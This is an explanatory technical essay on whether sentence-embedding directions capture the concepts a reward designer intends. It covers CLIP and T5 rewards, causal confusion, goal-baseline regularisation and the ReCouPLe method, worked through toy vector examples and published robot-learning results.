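# Do Sentence Embedding Directions Encode the Concepts a Reward Designer Intends?

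## What does it mean to turn a reason into a direction?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, to choose actions that earn a high score from a function called the reward. An adequate reward for a robot that tidies a table is hard to write by hand, so engineers often fit one to human judgements, which is called a reward model. Some recent methods also use a sentence in which a person says what they want or why they preferred one behaviour to another. Software converts the sentence into a list of numbers that helps determine what the reward model scores.

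Suppose a robot arm faces two cubes of different sizes. An annotator watches two recordings, prefers the one in which the arm lifts the larger cube, and adds the reason "because the cube is larger". In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of this task with a program in the annotator's place. Their method replaces the reason with a vector from a language model and projects the robot's recorded movements onto it. They hope the vector represents only size.

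### Vectors, angles and projections

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called an embedding. The input may be a sentence, an image or a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one recording). Real embeddings contain hundreds of unlabeled numbers, but suppose for simplicity that a trajectory encoder outputs only two. The first rises with the size of the cube the arm lifts, and the second rises with the cube's redness. Lifting a large red cube gives (1, 1), and lifting a large blue one gives (1, −1). Suppose also that a text encoder turns the annotator's reason into (4, 3).

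The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The reason's dot product is 4×1 + 3×1 = 7 with the large red cube and 4×1 + 3×(−1) = 1 with the large blue cube. Dot products grow with the lengths of the vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of (4, 3) is 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is 0.99 for the red cube and 0.14 for the blue one. Doubling every number in a trajectory's embedding would double its dot product with the reason but not change the cosine, so the two measures can rank trajectories differently.

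Orthogonal projection splits an embedding φ into a part that lies along the reason vector ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

For the large blue cube the fraction is 1/25, so the part along the reason (4, 3) is (0.16, 0.12) and the remainder is (0.84, −1.12). A direction, or axis, is a vector considered without its length, and projecting an input onto it gives one score. Projection removes only what lies at right angles to the axis, and (4, 3) contains a good deal of redness, so redness still affects the score.

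### Text encoders and dual encoders

A text encoder first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network gives each token a vector that depends on the tokens around it, and a last operation merges these vectors into one. The usual choice is mean pooling, which simply averages the n token vectors:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

*Sentence-T5* (Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues, 2021) uses T5, a language model with an encoder and a decoder. It compares this average with the encoder's output for the first token and with the decoder's first output. Hwang and colleagues also use a pretrained T5 encoder, and they keep it frozen, so their training does not change its weights.

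T5 learned from text alone, whereas a dual encoder couples a text encoder with an image encoder so that sentences and pictures share one space. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from captioned images. Its training raises the cosine of matching pairs and lowers the cosine of mismatched ones (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*). The newer SigLIP 2, trained on 10 billion images, learned to classify every pairing of an image with a text as a match or a mismatch (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). After such training, the cosine between a picture and a sentence already measures how well they fit, and *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP's cosine directly as a reward.

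When both encoders are frozen, the sentence vector is compared with the image vector without further training, so it must already encode the concept. With a text-only encoder such as T5, someone has to train a trajectory encoder around the frozen sentence vector, and the training data determine which trajectories are mapped to its direction. The sentence vector then works partly as a label to which training attaches a concept.

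### Learning from comparisons, and causal confusion

Most reward models of this kind learn from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model turns the rewards r of two trajectories A and B into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

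In the lifting task of Hwang and colleagues, the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue in every training comparison, so a reward for redness fits the data just as well as a reward for size. Causal confusion occurs when a learned reward relies on a feature that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour in training. The toy embeddings show how easily this can happen. Suppose the reward is the dot product with the reason vector, and compare the candidate (4, 3) with a second candidate, (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0.96.

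| The arm lifts | Embedding | Reward with (4, 3) | Reward with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| large red cube | (1, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| small blue cube | (−1, −1) | −7 | −7 |
| large blue cube | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| small red cube | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The top two rows are the training data. Candidates (4, 3) and (3, 4) give identical results on these rows, with a probability above 99.999% for the correct choice. When the colours are swapped, (4, 3) gives the large cube an 88% chance of being preferred, while (3, 4) gives it 12%.

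Hwang and colleagues measured the same collapse in reward models trained on choices without reasons. On the lifting task, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly fell from 98% to 54% when the colours were swapped, which is close to guessing. With camera images as input it fell from 83% to 17%, and on a pulling task from 100% to 5%, so these models were following colour fairly consistently. But accuracy stayed at 99% on a pushing task with numerical inputs, so swapping the colours does not always cause a collapse.

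This pattern is older than reward models that use language. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) described it in policies that copy an expert, where a telltale symptom was that giving the policy more information made it worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always to the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. A bare choice between two recordings carries at most one bit of information and cannot separate explanations such as "run right" and "fetch the coin". A stated reason could separate them, provided that its meaning reaches the reward.

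### Four steps at which meaning can be lost

An annotator expresses an intention in a sentence, an embedding model turns the sentence into a vector, the vector is used to compute a score, and training on that score shapes the robot's behaviour.

People do not reliably report their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and justify their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected answer by citing its content. People can also mean different things by the same word. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback),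 observe that consistency checks will not reveal this difference, because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently. The size of a cube is much easier to judge than the quality of unfamiliar text, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where differences are clear. But even "the cube is larger" doesn't specify what the cube is larger than. The cube experiments provide no evidence on how well people state their reasons, because a program supplied the reasons using the same rule that determined the preferences.

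Averaging a sentence's token vectors into one vector can lose information, because two quite different sets of token vectors can have the same mean. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures how severe this problem is on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT, an older general-purpose language model, averaged 0.396, while GTE, an embedding model fine-tuned from BERT, averaged 0.018. The paper attributes such robustness to token vectors that lie close together within each text, so that the mean represents them well. Fine-tuning usually helped, though one popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored worse than the model it was tuned from (0.313 against 0.242). These results are less reassuring for reasons than for Wikipedia texts, because two reasons may differ by a single word, as "the cube is larger" and "the cube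 is not larger" do, and two random Wikipedia texts hardly ever do. Some encoders also discard information before any averaging. For example, SigLIP 2 converts its text to lower case and sets the text length to 64 tokens.

A vector can contain a concept and still produce a poor score for it. Ni and colleagues tested averaged T5 vectors without any fine-tuning. Linear classifiers fitted on the vectors reached an average accuracy of 89% over seven tasks, ahead of several encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned for sentences. But the cosines between the same vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with human ratings of sentence similarity. Contrastive fine-tuning, which pulls related sentences together and pushes others apart, raised the correlation to 0.83. The original vectors therefore contained information that the plain cosine did not extract. Fitting a classifier means searching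 for a direction that separates the cases, whereas a reason vector is just the encoder's output for a sentence, without any such search.

The image embedding, the other factor in the product, can also cause error. Koussios and colleagues kept the sentence vector fixed and fine-tuned only the image encoder, without reward labels. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the reward's distance from the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28, where 0 means the two are equivalent. They had first trained the model on the true reward until it was partly competent, so the result shows that image-side error exists, but not how large it is in an untouched model.

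Training then pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no comparison covered. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to more than 52,000 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm feeds a patient. The reward model ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In most training recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model was 92.8% accurate, but the policy succeeded in only 1.3% of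 attempts. The reward models also scored these failing policies above the good ones, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the policy's training. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and poor resulting behaviour reward misidentification.

### Four tests of a faithful direction

A direction is faithful if its score rises with the intended concept in every relevant context and does not change with anything else. Four more specific tests follow from this definition.

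A direction has correct polarity if a larger cube raises the score when everything else stays the same, and if denying the reason does not have the same effect as stating it. Both toy vectors meet the first condition, which concerns trajectories. With (3, 4), for instance, a red cube scores 7 if it is large and 1 if it is small.

With a faithful direction, the score also doesn't depend on other concepts, so repainting the cube should not change it. Both toy vectors fail this test. With (4, 3), repainting the large red cube blue lowers its score by 6 points, almost as much as shrinking it, which lowers the score by 8. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same requirement to reward models for written answers, whose scores should not depend on attributes such as length and style. The test is strict, and (4, 3) still ranks all four cases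 in the table correctly. Its error would matter when two objects differed a little in size and a lot in colour.

The direction should also stay the same across contexts. The change in an embedding that marks "larger" for a cube should also mark it for a box, during pushing as well as lifting. Hwang and colleagues depend on this because they reuse one sentence across four manipulation tasks. The spoon example fails this requirement because a lower signed difference is good when the spoon is in front of the face but bad when it is behind it.

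Finally, the vector has to capture how words combine. "A large red cube beside a small blue cube" and "a small red cube beside a large blue cube" contain the same words but describe opposite arrangements. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) explains that developers tune the underlying encoders on tasks such as entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another, because sentences have properties of meaning that their separate words lack. Mean pooling does not by itself erase word order, because each token's vector already depends on its neighbours, but it is not guaranteed to preserve enough information about how the words combine. For example, one paraphrase that Hwang and colleagues tried, "smaller cube is not picked", should have a vector close to that of "larger cube is picked", despite the words "smaller" and "not".

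If both encoders are frozen, a designer can run all of these tests before training any policy. If the trajectory encoder is trained, the tests on trajectories must wait until its training is finished, because that training determines what lies along the axis. Tests on sentences alone are still informative. If the text encoder gives a reason and its denial nearly the same vector, no trajectory encoder can give the two very different scores unless its embeddings have very large norms.

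## How does a sentence become a reward when the encoders are frozen?

A frozen dual encoder such as CLIP lets a designer turn a sentence into a reward without collecting preference comparisons. Rocamonde and colleagues did this in 2023 with a simulated humanoid robot. The text encoder converts a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" into a vector once, before training starts. During training, software renders each state of the robot as an image, which the image encoder converts into a vector. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals s·g when the image vector s and the sentence vector g are scaled to length 1.

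### Measuring from a baseline sentence

A picture of a standing humanoid also fits "a humanoid robot kneeling" fairly well, because it shows a humanoid robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot", whose unit vector is b. Let L be the straight line through b and g. The regularised reward is

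$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2$$

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 s·g. At α = 1 the image vector is replaced by its projection onto the line, and only its position along the line counts. Every point on the line can be written as b + t(g − b), with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the goal. Orthogonal projection gives

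$$t = \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\lVert g-b\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s\cdot g - s\cdot b}{2(1 - g\cdot b)}$$

The numerator expands to s·g − s·b + 1 − g·b and the denominator to 2(1 − g·b), which produces the right-hand side. An image that fits both sentences equally well therefore sits halfway, at t = ½. The reward at α = 1 is 1 − (1 − g·b)(1 − t)², which peaks at t = 1 and falls beyond that.

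Suppose that g·b = 0.8 and that three images have the following (invented) cosines with the two sentences.

| Image | s·g | s·b | t | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crouching, well lit | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.968 |
| kneeling, in shadow | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.972 |
| standing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.425 | 0.24 | 0.934 |

The crouching robot scores higher under the plain cosine because its picture fits any sentence about a humanoid robot better. With the projection at α = 1, the kneeling robot scores higher because the reward depends on the image only through the gap s·g − s·b. Subtracting a baseline probably helps because the vectors of different sentences share a large component. Over the range shown, a larger gap always means a higher reward, since an image in this example would need a gap of 0.2, four times the largest in the table, to reach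 t = 1.

For values of α in between, the reward can be split into two penalties. If u is the part of the image vector that lies off the line, then

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - (1 - g\cdot b)(1-t)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Raising α shrinks the penalty for being off the line. In the example, the kneeling robot's reward overtakes the crouching robot's at α ≈ 0.66. Rocamonde and colleagues did not recommend α = 1, because g − b may miss something relevant to the task. They found most intermediate values better than either extreme.

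### What the humanoid learned

They tried eight poses, using the first prompt they wrote for each. The simulator provides a true reward only for standing up, so one author watched 100 recordings per task and counted a recording as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. They judged the policy with the highest CLIP reward over four training runs. The main results used the plain cosine (α = 0).

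| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| hands on hips | 64% |
| arms crossed | 0% |
| standing on one leg | 0% |

These results are impressive because a reward for the lotus position would be laborious to write by hand. For these five poses, the sentence vector ranked the right images high enough to lead a policy to them. This required less than a direction that faithfully encodes the pose, because the score only had to be highest at the goal among the states the policy encountered, and the robot, background and camera never changed during a run.

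The failures are harder to interpret. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for the robot because its feet are round. They attribute the two arm-pose failures to CLIP, since both poses look much like ordinary standing. The prompts may also have contributed, because they include "standing up", which a robot satisfies just by standing. But the successful prompt for raised arms has the same form. Regularisation did not fix any of the three tasks, and larger values of α made them worse. The baseline was "a humanoid robot" for every pose, so g − b still contained "standing up". A baseline that already mentioned standing would have isolated the arms better.

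In the kneeling task, the policy succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The sentence and its vector were the same in all three conditions, so the low initial figure was due to the images. Textures also mattered in a simpler task, in which a car has to climb a hill. Training failed with the default drawing and succeeded once the hill and car had textures.

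The other experiment compared four CLIP models. The robot learned to kneel only when the reward came from the largest model. Its success rate was 100% with that model and 0% with the other three. Yet the distance between the CLIP reward and human labels shrank smoothly as the models grew, so a designer could not have predicted from that distance alone at what size training would start to succeed. The text and image encoders both change with model size, so the comparison cannot show which one limited the smaller models.

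The measure behind that distance is useful in its own right. When the true reward is a yes/no label (goal reached or not), its correlation with the CLIP reward is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\; g\cdot(\bar{s}_{\text{goal}} - \bar{s}_{\text{other}})$$

where the σs are standard deviations and the s̄s are the average image vectors of goal states and of all other states. The dot product is positive if the sentence vector has the correct polarity on average. Dividing by σ for the CLIP reward penalises variation that has nothing to do with the goal. A designer with a few hundred labelled images can compute this before training a policy, though the answer holds only for the kinds of states in the sample.

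### Rewards from a difference between sentences

A related reward multiplies a change in the image by a difference between two sentences. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested a CLIP version that they take from an earlier method called ZeST:

$$r_t = (s_t - s_0)\cdot(g - g')$$

Here s₀ is the first image of the episode and g′ is the vector of the opposite instruction, for example "close microwave" if g stands for "open microwave". Multiplying out gives s_t·g − s_t·g′ minus a term that is constant over the episode. For a given pair of sentences and unit vectors, this reward therefore ranks the images of an episode exactly as t does, but it has no peak and keeps growing along g − g′. Using an opposite instead of a neutral baseline also makes the method depend on how well the encoder separates "open" from "close". If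 the two vectors are nearly the same, the subtraction leaves little except incidental differences in wording.

Google DeepMind's version, which Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) describe in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, lets the goal sentence compete with many other goals. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities that sum to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability of the right goal exceeds a threshold. With only two sentences, the probability is

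$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s\cdot g - s\cdot b)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature τ sets how sharply it responds. This is again a function of the gap alone. What the reward tracks thus depends on the competitors as much as on the goal sentence, and a goal has to beat only the alternatives that somebody listed.

Baumli and colleagues could compare the CLIP reward with a true reward, because their simulated house and emulated Android phone both provide one. As agents earned more CLIP reward, they also earned more true reward, though a gap between the two persisted. Within the training budget, the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. Larger CLIP models (from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters) judged success more accurately and produced better agents. A description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than a command to open the app,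 presumably because CLIP was trained on captions, which are rarely written as commands.

Adeniji and colleagues were less optimistic. They plotted the rewards of three vision-language models, including the CLIP version, over an expert's successful episode and found that the rewards were noisy and did not rise smoothly. They therefore used such rewards only for pretraining, where the robot tries out varied behaviour, and then trained on hand-written task rewards. Most of their experiments used a different frozen model, R3M, which learned from videos of people doing everyday tasks. In one of these experiments, they replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Pretraining on the snippets helped about as much as pretraining on sensible instructions when there was no extra bonus for novelty, but clearly less when there was. A reward computed from a sentence can therefore improve a policy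 even when the sentence has no bearing on the task, so improvement alone is weak evidence that the meaning encoded in the vector influenced what the robot learned.

### Reward-Zero

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract an image instead of a second sentence. Their score for an image is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\; s\cdot g - 0.3\; s\cdot s_0$$

Reward-Zero's score rises as the image comes to fit the goal sentence and as it departs from the episode's first frame. Reward-Zero tests the score on six successful recordings of five simulated robot tasks, using four frames from each recording, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose on 13 of the 18 steps between frames. It rose from the first frame to the last in all six recordings, but at every step in only two. Two other pipelines, in which a model captions the image and a text encoder compares the caption with the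 goal, produced rising scores on 12 of the 18 steps. They took about two seconds per frame, compared with five milliseconds for Reward-Zero.

These figures reveal less about the sentence vector than they seem to. The change in score since the first frame is

$$\Phi(s) - \Phi(s_0) = 0.7\,(s\cdot g - s_0\cdot g) + 0.3\,(1 - s\cdot s_0)$$

and the last term can never be negative, whatever the sentence. If a later frame has a cosine of 0.90 with the first, that term adds 0.03, and the fit with the goal sentence would have to drop by more than 0.043 to cancel it. Six of the 18 steps start from the first frame, and so do all six of the first-to-last comparisons. An unrelated sentence might well pass many of them, and running the benchmark with one would be a cheap control.

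Testing only on successful demonstrations adds to the problem. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who survey 114 robotic reward models in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that any score that rises with time will agree with the frame order of a successful demonstration. Such a test cannot show how the score responds when the robot stalls or undoes its progress.

Reward-Zero was least reliable when the relevant object was small. In the peg-insertion task, the peg is about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP receives. This CLIP model divides images into 32-by-32-pixel patches, so the whole peg can fit inside one patch, and rewording the sentence would not fix that. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies, they added their reward to a hand-written one. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a target, policies trained with the combined reward learned faster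 than those trained with the hand-written reward alone. This suggests that the score is useful as a supplement, but it does not show that the sentence could specify the task by itself.

### Tests against true task rewards

The plain cosine has worked much less well for robot manipulation than it did for the humanoid's poses. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) trained policies with different rewards on seven tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

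| Reward | Average success over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 4.8% |
| sparse task reward | 69.6% |
| hand-written dense reward | 99.3% |

The CLIP reward is dense, meaning that it gives feedback at every step, whereas a sparse reward typically gives feedback only for success. Sparse feedback therefore cannot explain the CLIP reward's poor result. The reward produced no successes on four of the seven tasks, including opening a drawer. Its policies also failed all 20 attempts at each of three tasks on a real arm, but this adds little evidence because they had already failed in the matching simulations.

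The drawer result contrasts with Reward-Zero, whose score rose reliably as a drawer opened in successful recordings. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the simulators and formulas differ. Ordering the frames of a successful recording is easier than guiding a policy that starts by producing thousands of images of failure, some of which may happen to score well.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the CLIP reward to the true task reward instead of replacing it, again with a simulated humanoid. The scores below are out of 1,000 and averaged over three runs.

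| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP reward added |
|---|---|---|
| run | 648 | 15 |
| climb stairs | 283 | 45 |
| sit (simple) | 822 | 294 |
| stand | 577 | 729 |
| balance (simple) | 257 | 654 |

Their explanation for the running result is that a single image cannot depict a rhythm, so the robot earns the most by holding whichever pose looks most like running instead of actually running. Even a perfectly faithful direction would have this limit when each input is one frame. The explanation doesn't cover sitting, which also got worse even though it is a pose. The runs also varied a lot (the standard deviation for balancing was 335), and on ten Meta-World tasks the CLIP reward made almost no difference, with an average success of 47% against 44% without it. To save computation, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate model to the CLIP scores. They also used the second-largest of the CLIP models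 that Rocamonde and colleagues had compared, which had failed to teach kneeling, so the largest might have done better.

Rewarding behavior that doesn't match the instruction can harm learning more than failing to reward behavior that does, and can be worse than giving no instruction-based reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that cosine rewards gave high scores to recordings paired with deliberately altered instructions in three game-like environments. It also found that simulated rewards given in error slowed learning, and that agents trained on them did worse than an agent that got no reward for following instructions.

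None of these policy results separates the effect of the sentence vector from that of the image vector. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings directly. They took images of five Meta-World tasks from three camera positions and found that the image vectors clustered by camera, not by task. When they compared images of the five tasks with the five instructions, the matching pairs hardly stood out from the mismatched ones. Along a recording of a perfect button press, the CLIP reward fluctuated and sometimes dropped as the arm neared the button. The poor match between images and instructions could come from either encoder, but the clustering by camera involves only the image encoder.

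To address this, they fine-tuned the image encoder on 500 images so that it would ignore the camera, split each task into stages, and partly projected the text and image vectors onto task directions. The text direction runs from "robot arm" to an instruction such as "robot press button", much as in goal-baseline regularisation, and the image direction runs from a picture of the start to a picture of the goal. Leaving out the projection slowed learning but did not lower final success, whereas going back to the original image encoder reduced performance. On these tasks, then, fine-tuning the image encoder mattered more than projecting onto task directions. The goal pictures also supply information that the sentence does not.

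Much of the field has since moved away from using the cosine between frozen embeddings as a reward. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) keeps the cosine but trains the encoders so that their vectors change steadily as an action proceeds. On three video clips, its reward moved in opposite directions for contrasting actions, as it should. *TOPReward* (2026) replaces the sentence vector and computes its score from the token probabilities of a model that processes video and text together. Other recent evaluators learn from robot recordings that include failures. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select among them, but the step-by-step scores still tracked how much of an attempt had elapsed more closely than whether the task's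 conditions held.

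## How does a stated reason steer a reward model in training?

Nothing in T5 links the word "larger" to the number in a robot's state that records a cube's size. The trajectory encoder has to learn that link in training, while the sentence vector stays frozen, so a stated reason can steer the reward only through this training.

### Earlier ways of telling a reward model why

Tien and colleagues traced part of the causal confusion they found to irrelevant inputs. In one task, a robot arm reaches for a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort spent. The reward model also received the arm's joint angles and velocities. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the resulting policy made the arm fold up and spin. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, so the researchers suggested asking people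 which features matter.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two mushrooms and named the features behind their choice. The method assumes that unmentioned features are irrelevant and swaps their values to make new training pairs. Applied to the cubes, it would turn "large red beats small blue, because of size" into "large blue beats small red", which a reward for redness gets wrong. In simulations and a study with 36 people, the method produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone. But it requires a fixed list of features (six for the mushrooms) and a reward that is a weighted sum of them.

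*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people write freely and uses GPT-4 to label the text. For each feature on a short list, such as speed or distance to humans, GPT-4 labels whether the person approved of the behaviour and whether the feature's value was high or low. Software then finds the matching stretch of the preferred recording, and training raises or lowers the reward there. GPT-4 matched a human labeller on the feature in 86% of cases, on approval in 77% and on the high or low value in 80%. These errors matter, but anyone can read the output and correct a wrong sign before training starts.

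A feature list is not strictly necessary. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes learning a shared space for trajectories and comparative remarks from data. Participants rated the results 23.9% higher on average than those of learning from comparisons alone. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), also works without a list and uses the reason's vector as an axis.

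### Splitting the reward

In ReCouPLe, every task has a description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", and a comparison can come with a reason. The frozen T5 encoder turns the description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each step of a recording into a vector, and the trajectory embedding φ is the sum of these vectors. The reward is the dot product φ·θ.

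The method then splits φ along ψ by the orthogonal projection from the first section. Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward as well:

$$r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta = \frac{(\phi\cdot\psi)\,(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}, \qquad r_{\perp} = \phi\cdot\theta - r_{\parallel}$$

Hwang and colleagues call r∥ the causal component because it should contain whatever the reason mentions. Of its two dot products, only φ·ψ varies from one recording to another. The other, ψ·θ, depends only on the two texts and sets the scale and sign of r∥. As an example, we can take the toy reason (4, 3) again, with a large red cube at (1, 1) and a small blue one at (−1, −1), and try three invented task vectors.

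| Task vector θ | ψ·θ | r∥, large red | r∥, small blue | Probability of choosing large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 15 | 4.2 | −4.2 | over 99.9% |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, −3) | −5 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 6% |

If the two texts' vectors are orthogonal, r∥ is zero for every recording, and a loss computed from r∥ gives the encoder no training signal. If their dot product is negative, the encoder can fit the preferences only by scoring the preferred recordings lower along the reason's axis. Neither case probably occurs with real T5 vectors, because sentence vectors tend to share a large common component and the cube tasks repeat the word "larger" in both texts. Hwang and colleagues do not report the dot products.

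Because the method projects onto the line spanned by ψ, r∥ does not depend on ψ's sign or length. Replacing ψ with −ψ reverses the sign of both dot products in the numerator, which leaves r∥ unchanged, and the length of ψ cancels. If T5 gave "the cube is smaller" exactly the opposite vector from "the cube is larger", the two reasons would train identical rewards. The preference labels alone would determine whether the reward favored larger or smaller cubes.

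### The three losses

Let Δ∥ be the preferred recording's r∥ minus the other recording's, and define Δ⊥ in the same way for r⊥. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to r∥ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\parallel})$$

This puts no direct pressure on r⊥, which still counts towards the reward. A consistency loss therefore limits how much r⊥ may influence the choice, and it comes in two variants. ReCouPLe-EC (equality constraint) penalises any difference, while ReCouPLe-IC (inequality constraint) asks only that the reason-aligned difference be the larger one:

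$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EC}} = \Delta_{\perp}^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IC}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} - \Delta_{\perp}) - \log \sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} + \Delta_{\perp})$$

On its own, the first term of the IC loss would reward the encoder for making r⊥ higher for the wrong recording. The second term, the ordinary loss on the total reward, counteracts this. Their sum is lowest at Δ⊥ = 0, but it pushes Δ⊥ towards zero only weakly when Δ∥ is large. For example, at Δ∥ = 4, raising Δ⊥ from 0 to 2 increases the IC loss from 0.04 to 0.13, while the unweighted EC loss rises from 0 to 4. Hwang and colleagues recommend EC when a few recurring reasons explain most preferences and the recordings otherwise differ little, and IC when the data are more varied.

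The remaining loss, the ratio regulariser, penalises cases where |r∥| exceeds a fraction α of |r∥| + |r⊥|. It is meant to stop the encoder from moving the entire reward onto the reason's axis. It doesn't conflict with EC, because the encoder can give both recordings in a pair the same large r⊥. For example, if α = 0.5 and the recordings have r∥ values of 4.2 and −4.2, an r⊥ of 4.2 for both satisfies the regulariser. The totals are then 8.4 and 0, with the same difference as before.

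ReCouPLe uses the reason only during training. The deployed reward, φ·θ, depends only on the recording and the task description. A new reason therefore has no effect until someone retrains the trajectory encoder, whereas rewriting the sentence behind a CLIP reward changes the reward immediately.

### Results with swapped colours

The recordings in the cube experiments came from policies that Hwang and colleagues had trained to handle either the larger or the smaller cube. Every comparison had the same synthetic reason, "the cube is larger". During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks.

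The paper compares ReCouPLe with two multi-task baselines that use the same reward formula, φ·θ. BT-Multi learns from the choices alone. RFP, adapted from Peng and colleagues' method, adds a Bradley-Terry loss on φ·ψ but does not split the embedding. The table gives the percentage of colour-swapped pairs that each method ranked correctly when the encoder received numerical states. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

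| | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT-Multi | 60.0 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 100 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| RFP | 62.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 91.3 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0 | 94.0 | 77.3 | 100 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 100 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

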